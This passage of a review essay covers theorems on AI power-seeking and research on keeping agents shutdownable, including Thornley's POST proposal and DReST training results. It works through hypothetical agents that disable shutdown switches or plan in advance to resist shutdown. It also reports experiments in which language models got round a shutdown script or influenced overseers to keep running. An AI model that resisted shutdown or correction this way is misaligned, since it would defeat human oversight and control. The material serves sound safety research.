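The theorem applies only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs, and Turner and colleagues write that learned policies are rarely optimal. The copies must also be exact, so irregular randomness in the environment can prevent the proof from applying.

Another limit is the equal weight given to every member of an orbit. Designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so some members are more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but think it may be hard to specify the members that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

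Gaining POWER can also be a detour. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a state from which it can reach three final outcomes, and the second to a state from which it can reach only two of them. The first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But for two thirds of the random reward functions, the best outcome is one of the two that both states can reach, and the agent does best to take the second action. The first state still has more POWER because POWER is an average, so a large advantage in a third of the cases can outweigh a small disadvantage in the rest.

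The paper states that its results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his thesis, which contains the same theorem, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction relies on assumptions about the real world that are not part of the proof. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, cites the theorem in a section on why capable systems develop self-preservation goals, although the theorem does not describe how systems develop goals.

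### Agents that do not maximise reward

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that makes it choose from the first set can be permuted into one that makes it choose from the second.

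A simplified Pac-Man game illustrates the result. It has three possible outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign them utilities of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that maximises utility dies in two of the six and eats a fruit in the other four. Other procedures show the same tendency. One takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and makes Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

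The main theorem applies to procedures with several such permutations. If n permutations always move the choice from set A to set B, and never produce the same setting twice, then every orbit has at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. The three swaps in the shutdown calculation are a case with n = 3. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, if an agent picks whichever of five first moves has the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings lead it to another move as lead it to "down".

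The theorem implies that most goals favour a larger set of outcomes over a smaller one, whether or not the larger set gives the agent more power. "Not down" includes more outcomes than "down", though it is no more powerful. A conclusion about power requires the further assumption that only an agent that stays alive or keeps its options open can reach the larger set, as in the Pac-Man example.

For trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli apply the definition to the training process. The setting is what the designers put in, and the output is a probability for each way the trained agent might behave. Unlike the earlier theorem, this approach does not require the trained agent to pursue its reward. They argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because a method is useful when designers can direct it to many tasks. They describe as speculation the further claim that the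 resulting agents would take power from humanity. Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) contains another theorem in this line of work.

### Ranking situations by power without a reward distribution

All these theorems use states and rewards, or permutations of a particular setting. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looked for a more general result using decision trees. The agent makes choices, chance events occur, and each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome, with no discounting and no rewards along the way. Each strategy gives a probability for every outcome, called a lottery, and Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from.

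He draws the agent's utility function at random, under three conditions, to represent ignorance of its goals. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change a utility function's probability, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which the next section covers. The table shows four ways in which situation X might offer more power than situation Y, and what each implies about the agent's choice between them.

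| X offers more power than Y if its set of lotteries | Probability that a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| contains all of Y's lotteries and others | above 50% |
| contains all of Y's lotteries with room to spare in every direction | 100% |
| contains all of Y's lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, and others | at least 50% |
| contains all of Y's lotteries after relabelling, with room to spare in every direction | above 50% |

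The second row is the strongest. If the best lottery in Y lies strictly inside X's set, the agent can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and stay inside that set. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others therefore prefers X, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Survival usually fits the second row, and otherwise the first, provided that a living agent can produce the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information also never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. But most real actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

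The figure in the third row can be exactly 50%. Suppose the first option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the second lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the first option, the second option contains its lottery and one other. An agent takes the first option if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. These preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), never changes which option an agent takes.

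Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can work for every random agent. Take ten possible outcomes and two options:

- Option 1: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- Option 2: the agent picks one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/12, while each of the others has 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from Option 1 and 11/12 from Option 2. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/9 from Option 1 and 1/4 from Option 2. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and others in which nearly all are hard to please. Whichever option the ranking puts higher, a random agent is more likely to choose the other under some permitted distribution.

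POWER assigns a number to every state, but only once someone has chosen a distribution over utilities. If utilities are independent and uniform, the expected utility of the best choice averages 0.55 under Option 1 and 0.57 under Option 2. These averages are a poor guide to what an agent would choose if it mainly wanted to avoid a single disaster.

Near-absolute power is the exception. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it can choose any possible lottery over outcomes, and no other position would give it higher expected utility, whatever its goals. Slightly less power lowers expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. But if advanced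 agents live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, the usefulness of power may predict little about what they do.

### From valuing power to pursuing it

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that certain things would help with most goals, so many agents will pursue them. The philosopher Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. An agent that wants to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to acquire resources.

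Gallow tests the second claim by drawing an agent's desires at random. Every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, the probabilities are symmetric around that value, and how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. The agent may also care about how it reaches an outcome. Under these assumptions, an agent making a single decision between any two actions is equally likely to prefer either.

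With three or more actions, a bias appears. Suppose that the first action leads to one world for certain, the second to either of two worlds with equal probability, and the third to any of four, with all seven worlds different. If the agent's desires follow independent normal distributions with the same spread, the expected utility of the first action varies most, because averaging over several worlds evens out good and bad ones. The first action is therefore the best of the three 38% of the time, the second 33% and the third 29%. (The first is also the one most often worst.)

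Gallow finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that give more choices later. He finds none towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement as such. The first bias can even work against survival, because the continued existence of a new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance than its destruction would, although survival usually gives the agent more choices later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

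Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to achieve one's goals without sacrifice, then every agent would benefit from it, just as every agent would benefit from free birthday candles that it had a use for. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but replies that they imply agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, and that they cover survival and information as special cases. This answers the triviality objection but doesn't show that the sacrifices would be large, and the argument for catastrophe depends on their size.

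One reply to Gallow is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology with few drawbacks, so it would pursue them even if people do not. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid. He is right about drawbacks such as harm to others, which matter only to an agent that minds them. His answer is less convincing for time, because an agent that can do the same work in half the time gives up less of whatever else it wanted to do.

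### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds a third claim to the two that Gallow separates. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, but few rob banks and fewer still want to rule the world, partly because they also care about other things.

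Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports a different premise. If an agent were already trying to disempower humanity, its tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop it. The theorem does not show that an agent would try to disempower humanity. For that step, Turner and colleagues rely on a conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

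The theorem concerns an agent that can simply choose not to enter Off. To get from there to that conclusion, one would also have to show that the agent would act against a person trying to shut it down, that its best way to do so would be to take power from people rather than, say, hide or make itself useful, and that it would need so much power that humanity could not recover.

Even the first step depends on how much reward the agent must give up. Suppose that an agent in Right A earns 1 per step at γ = 0.9, and that after every step a person switches it off for good with probability p, after which it earns nothing. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which is 9.17 if p is 1% and 6.90 if p is 5%. The agent could instead spend the current step disabling the switch, which earns nothing now but 1 at every later step, for a value of 9. It therefore disables the switch if p is 5% but not if p is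 1%, although it would benefit from a disabled switch in both cases. Disempowering all of humanity would presumably mean giving up far more than one step's reward. Tarsney's exception matters here because an agent that could do it quickly and reliably would have less reason to hold back.

For his next objection, Thorstad replaces Off with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of counting argument implies that most agents will go there. In the running example with uniform rewards, replacing Off with ten such states raises the chance that this option is best from 24% to 76% for an agent that maximises average reward. Either designers can use this trick to make agents harmless, or agents would see that the dream states are much alike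 and treat them as one, in which case the number of states should not have mattered in the original argument either.

The second possibility seems more likely, and it affects the original result too. If all ten dream states must have the same reward, the chance falls back to 24%. Likewise, if Right A and Right B must have the same reward, the chance that shutdown is best rises from 24% to 30%. A defender of the theorem could plausibly reply that the states available to a running agent differ in more important ways than the dream states do, but that is a claim about what agents care about, and counting states is not enough to support it.

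Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the reward function it has, and the existence of permuted versions doesn't mean it came close to having one of them. A person who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not avoid the opposite values merely by luck, and adding blackmail and murder to the options does not make the person more likely to turn criminal. Training might similarly make harmful values unlikely even if they greatly outnumber the others.

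Turner and Tadepalli's result is a partial reply, because it concerns permutations of training settings that designers can change. But designers choose settings for a purpose, so the result does not show that a harmful setting is likely. The dispute therefore depends on whether training reliably produces the values that designers want. Thorstad accepts that it sometimes fails to. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. But he argues that such examples come from simple systems and do not come close to supporting the argument for catastrophe.

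As evidence that more capable systems understand such matters better, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons. Turner's thesis anticipates this kind of argument, noting that an AI may know what people want and still not act on it, because knowing their values is not the same as having them. The model's answer shows that it could recognise the harm when asked directly, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a goal on its own. Tarsney takes no position on whether future agents will have anything like random goals, but he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

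## What follows if an agent never makes a dominated choice?

Tarsney's results about power assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The usual defence is that any other agent will make some series of choices that leaves it worse off whatever happens, and that capable agents don't make such mistakes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, by contrast, uses dominance in trying to build agents that do not maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense, because agents that do will often give something up to avoid shutdown.

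### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay £1 to exchange any drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea and £10. It pays £1 each time to swap the tea for juice, the juice for coffee and the coffee for tea, and ends up with the same tea and £7. If it had refused all three trades, it would still have £10, so the sequence it chose is dominated, although it preferred the result of each trade to what it had before. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could repeat the offers until the agent ran out of money.

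This pump supports a ban on preferences that run in a circle. Expected utility theory needs more than that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
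- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Ruling out cyclic preferences establishes only part of transitivity, and completeness needs a separate money-pump argument. An agent that is indifferent between two options will choose either one if it is improved by a penny. If the agent still has no preference after such an improvement, its preferences are incomplete. For example, it may have no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and still have none when the beach holiday comes with £50, although it prefers the beach holiday with £50 to the one without. No utility function can represent these preferences, because skiing would need the same utility as two beach holidays whose utilities differ.

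Suppose this agent has the beach holiday with £50. A trader offers to exchange it for the skiing holiday, and later offers to exchange the skiing holiday for the beach holiday without the £50. If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it lacks a preference, it has a one in four chance of accepting both offers and losing £50. In the drinks pump, by contrast, the agent loses money every time.

In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used this reasoning to predict how machines would behave. As Tarsney summarises it, agents that do not maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, optimisation processes penalise such losses and so eliminate them, and a sufficiently optimised agent will therefore behave like an expected-utility maximiser. The argument does not need a trader who sets out to exploit the agent, because training itself would correct the wasteful behaviour. But training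 can only correct losses that occur, so an agent that never meets the wrong sequence of offers gets no correction. Wald's theorem does not solve this problem, because it starts from policies that already have a numerical value in every environment. Tarsney himself is sceptical of Yudkowsky's argument.

### Refusing what is worse than an earlier offer

Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated sequences. It only needs to refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent takes the skiing holiday, it turns down the beach holiday with £50, so it must later refuse the plain beach holiday. It can still end up with either the skiing holiday or the beach holiday with £50, and it prefers no other available option to either of these.

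*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) treats this as a case of resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that can do this doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences as a precaution against money pumps. Omohundro (2008) and Yudkowsky (2019) had both argued that an agent aware of money pumps would fill those gaps.

Another reply, from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, is that a preference between two options should not depend on the past, as it does under Thornley's rule. An agent with a skiing holiday may accept the plain beach holiday if it never had the £50, but not if it did, even though the options are the same in both cases. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to an engineer. If somebody can build an agent that sticks to its plans, the agent avoids the loss whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

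That seems right as an answer to Yudkowsky. Training that removes sure losses could produce an agent with complete preferences, or one that remembers what it has turned down. The two can look alike on a single run. If an agent takes skiing and then refuses the plain beach, an observer could explain both choices with a utility function that ranks skiing highest. The difference appears only over many runs from different starting points. The rule also relies on accurate memory, so an agent that forgets the £50 can be money-pumped again.

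### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the problem of shutdown. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an agent goes through before it shuts down, and its length is the number of timesteps. He defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it has only those two options, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He then proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST:

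1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley wants an agent to lack a preference between short and long trajectories, however much either is improved or worsened. Such an agent, if it made paperclips, would prefer a short trajectory with 3 paperclips to a short one with 2, and a long one with 9 to a long one with 8. But it would choose at random between any short trajectory and any long one, even if the short one had 3 paperclips and the long one a million. By contrast, people who lack a preference between two flavours of ice cream usually develop one if either flavour gets bad enough.

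He wants such a large gap because exact indifference would be too fragile. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between the short trajectory with 3 units of some good and the long one with 9. If the long one improves to 9.01, the agent prefers it and might resist shutdown. If it drops to 8.99, the agent prefers the short one and might seek shutdown. Designers would have to make the agent exactly indifferent in every situation. Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, and Thornley in 2024, proved theorems to this effect, both of which assume completeness.

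Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to train an agent to do what people want and also fail to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He expects POST to be easier to instil than either, because the length of a trajectory is much simpler than what people want.

Thornley argues that POST does not imply the bad result of an agent choosing at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. He says that a competent agent in the real world chooses between lotteries rather than trajectories of known length, because every option leaves some probability, however small, of shutdown at each possible time. An agent that gave some length zero probability, he argues, could never revise that figure by Bayes' rule, whatever it later saw. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths, so the second clause of POST does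 not apply directly to that choice.

### Timestep dominance

Timestep dominance, a condition that Thornley introduced in *The shutdown problem* (2024), does apply. He now uses a similar form of it under the name Neutrality. One option timestep-dominates another if its expected result is at least as good given shutdown at each possible time, and better for at least one of those times. In the current version, both options must also give some probability to shutdown at the same times. An agent that satisfies the condition never chooses an option when another available option timestep-dominates it.

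Suppose that an agent can leave its shutdown button alone (A) or spend one unit of its resources on making early shutdown less likely (B):

| Option | Result if shutdown is early | Result if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 7.7 |

An expected-utility maximiser chooses B, because B's expected utility is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 8 = 7.7 and A's is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6. It would sacrifice up to 2.7 units for the change in probability, since B would be worth 8.7 without its one-unit loss. But A gives one unit more than B whether shutdown is early or late, so A timestep-dominates B. An agent that satisfies Thornley's condition therefore chooses A, even if B cuts the chance of early shutdown to one in a million.

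The only cases compared here are the times of shutdown. If we ignore when shutdown happened and compare the overall distributions of results, neither option stochastically dominates the other, because only B can give as little as 2, but A is far more likely to give 3 or less.

Thornley derives the condition from POST in two steps. First, he uses some further assumptions about competent agents to extend the lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths to lotteries that have no possible length in common. Second, he adds the principle that an agent which lacks a preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability from one to another. In his example, an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel. If you lack a preference between the flavours, you will not bribe the owner to bias the wheel. Early and late shutdown correspond to two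 of the flavours, and B corresponds to the bribe.

Thornley needs one more premise to conclude that the agent never resists shutdown, namely that for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown timestep-dominates it. He thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. If resisting takes no resources, the condition that the agent never makes a dominated choice rules out neither resisting nor allowing shutdown. The condition also concerns only attempts to affect when shutdown occurs. Obeying an instruction to stop is a separate requirement, part of what Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructability.

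### Where the condition is silent or gives bad results

Timestep dominance often fails to rank two options. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first plan is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late, so neither timestep-dominates the other. He therefore extends the condition with a few more axioms, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for the different shutdown times and ignores how likely each option makes each time. If designers put the utilities for all times on the same scale, the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. In the earlier table, A scores 12 and B scores 10. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. That person would still save for next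 year if they expected to be alive then.

A person with that belief might also be reckless. In another of his examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. Early shutdown is 99% likely if the agent steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. An agent that maximised the user's expected balance would work honestly, because that yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3. But stealing brings in an extra dollar no matter when shutdown occurs, so it timestep-dominates working.

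Thornley replies that such an agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it until it avoids theft. That is a good answer for mistakes people can undo, but it does not address irreversible damage the agent does before anyone shuts it down. He also points out that "shutdown" can mean receiving a particular signal. A robot hit by a car has not received that signal, so the condition does not stop it from waiting for a gap in the traffic.

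An agent can sometimes resist shutdown without giving anything up at any given shutdown time. For example, if the most convenient place for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button, an agent that builds there blocks the button without sacrificing anything to do so. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

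Successfully resisting shutdown can also be evidence of power. Suppose that allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late. Resisting gives 0 if shutdown is early and 10 if it is late, because an agent that resisted and survived would conclude that it could do more than it had thought. Neither option timestep-dominates the other, but on equal scales the extended condition favours resisting, by 10 to 4. Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. In his example, a feeble attempt gives 0 and 11, and reduces the chance of early shutdown only from 90% to 89.99%.

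Advance planning creates a harder problem. Suppose an agent is about to receive good or bad news, with equal probability. After bad news it will run until the late shutdown and earn 1 in total. After good news it has two options, taken from one of Thornley's footnotes:

| Option after good news | Result if shutdown is early | Result if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
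| Allow shutdown | 1 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Resist shutdown | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Once the good news has arrived, allowing shutdown timestep-dominates resisting, but before then the ranking is reversed. If the agent plans to allow shutdown, its average result given late shutdown is (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 6)/0.6 = 1.83. If it plans to resist, the average is (0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = 2.78, because good news makes up a larger share of the late-shutdown cases. Early shutdown gives 1 under either plan. An agent that could bind itself in advance would therefore arrange to resist. Thornley calls this "managing the news".

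The reversal violates independence and opens the agent to a money pump. Under the extended condition with equal scales, the agent would give up 0.1 units before the news to set up the resistance, then another 0.1 after good news to cancel it. It would end up 0.2 units worse off than if it had never set up the resistance. An agent that never makes a timestep-dominated choice at any single step can therefore still follow a dominated sequence.

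The agent could avoid the second fee by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down, since it turned down the chance to allow shutdown for free before the news arrived. But then its resistance to shutdown would remain. More generally, Thornley's answer to the completeness pump relies on an agent's ability to make a plan and stick to it, and that ability is also what an agent needs to manage the news. He accepts that such pumps might lead an agent to change its preferences and calls this a concern. He replies that binding itself or rewriting its preferences would use up the agent's resources, and that people would probably notice, since the agent will not spend resources to hide what it is doing.

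An agent that satisfies POST might still create other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf. According to a comment published with *Towards shutdownable agents*, the agent would do this if it looked worthwhile for every possible shutdown time. But the easiest agents to make are exact copies, which would share its indifference to the time of shutdown.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

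In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train for POST, using simple agents that collect coins in gridworlds, which are small maps made of square cells. They reported that the agents learned to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and to collect coins well within each length.

Their reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes in environments that look identical to it. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

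λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ (lambda) is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose its present trajectory length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the largest total value of coins it could collect in a trajectory of that length. If λ = 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long trajectory in the first two episodes, then the multiplier in the third is 0.8 for choosing long again and 1.25 for choosing short. The agent would do best by alternating, but it cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much coin value as it can. Randomising helps only because the history is hidden, since a fully observable MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise.

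The researchers score each policy on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the distribution over trajectory lengths: −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In one of their gridworlds, shutdown comes after two steps, and a button delays it by one step. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short trajectory and 4 on a long one. Ignoring the ordinary discount for delay, three policies score as follows:

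| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button and collect 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Press half the time and collect the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Never press and collect 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three are perfectly useful on this measure, although the first collects twice as many coins as the last.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved from simple tables of actions to neural networks, which they trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested on gridworlds the agents had not seen. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. A June 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models chose between written descriptions of trajectories, in kinds of task that had not appeared in their training. The test scores were:

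| Agent | Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | before DReST | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | after DReST | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | before DReST | 0.944 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | after DReST | 1.000 | 0.999 |

A neutrality of 0.75 in a single gridworld means choosing one of the two lengths about 79% of the time, so the gridworld agents still leaned noticeably towards one length. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful. Agents with the ordinary reward did better than the DReST agents in the training gridworlds but worse in the new ones, and the researchers suggest that random choice reduced overfitting.

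Random choice between known lengths matters only if it gets agents to turn down options like B. The first test of this was inconclusive. Cullen and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer in order to keep running. The model with ordinary training did so 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. But a model that had only learned to choose at random between two plausible answers would do so about 50% of the time.

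The June version has a better test, with 500 prompts that offer a choice like the one between A and B, where influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for every possible shutdown time. Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 before DReST training to 0.30 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Both final figures are well below one half, which general randomness would not explain. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

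An agent that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would have a probability of 0 of influencing its shutdown. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models rather than sampling answers. A system that sampled its actions, with a 0.30 probability of influencing its shutdown at each opportunity, would do so at least once in ten independent opportunities about 97% of the time.

In control prompts where influencing shutdown improved the score for every shutdown time, Qwen tended to do it, as Thornley's condition requires. When there was no penalty for doing so, Qwen was close to indifferent. Llama was reluctant in both cases, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid anything that affects shutdown. That might be good for safety, but it is not the behaviour the theory describes. None of these models had to carry out a long task or find its own way to resist shutdown, and the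 researchers plan tests in more complex environments.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares an agent trained with DReST to a tax dodger. The tax dodger reasons that he should not pay, because if he goes to jail he will wish he had kept his money, and if he doesn't he will be glad he kept it. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that chooses A over B compares the results for early and late shutdown separately and ignores that B makes late shutdown more likely.

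Thornley had already considered a similar case, from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether or not you return to a smashed windscreen, you will wish you had kept the $10, but you should still pay, because you would rather lose $10 than the windscreen. By contrast, an agent that satisfies POST does not prefer a late shutdown with 8 units to an early one with 3, so by its own preferences it gains nothing from B.

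This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly. But the user may well prefer 8 units to 3, and Thorstad's main complaint is about the user's loss, which he calls a safety tax. In the table above, choosing A reduces the expected result from 7.7 to 6. If late shutdown gave 1,000 units under A and 999 under B, choosing A would reduce it from about 949 to 502. Thorstad points out that such losses have no upper limit, since designers can always make the longer trajectory more valuable, and that the measure of usefulness hides them. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

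A defender could reply that the loss is large only if early shutdown is likely and the user would benefit from a later one. When a user controls the switch and wants the agent to continue, early shutdown is unlikely whatever the agent does. If its probability is 1% under A and 0.1% under B, A gives 8.94 on average and B gives 7.99, so the agent loses nothing by choosing A. The loss is more serious if third parties or automatic timers control shutdown, or if the agent provokes it, for example by stealing.

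Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it or prevent others from pressing it. The agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under this and other conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

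A request might change an agent's choice because it carries information. Suppose that shutdown is worth 0 to the agent, continuing normally is worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −40.5, and the agent prefers to stop. The agent might instead value compliance for its own sake. So it must care about either the catastrophe or what people want. Thorstad accepts this, but argues that anyone who expects agents to lack such concern, even after an emphatic warning, must argue for that separately. An agent may fail to do everything people want and still be far from causing a catastrophe.

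Thorstad thinks the experimental evidence does not settle the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models plainly to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, and notes that none of these tasks involved serious harm.

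Thorstad makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramár's theorem about trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, so the training gives no evidence about how the agent will act in situations it did not cover. Thorstad replies that current models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. His point undermines the assumption of equal probabilities, but a model could also generalise wrongly, as the agents that collected keys for their own sake did.

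Thornley's case for POST starts from this possibility. He lists several ways in which training an agent to care about people could fail: designers might reward the wrong behaviour, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards, nobody can yet check which lesson it learned, and it might work against its training. A request to stop gives an agent that cares only about paperclips no reason to stop, but such an agent could still satisfy POST. Whether designers could instil POST more reliably than concern for people is an empirical question, and *Towards shutdownable agents* lists a direct comparison between POST and other training targets as future work.

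## When is a human in control of an agent?

An agent that satisfies Thornley's condition will not give anything up to change the time of its shutdown, but it might still ignore a person who tells it to stop. Corrigibility is the broader property of accepting correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave four informal criteria for it. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them;
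2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

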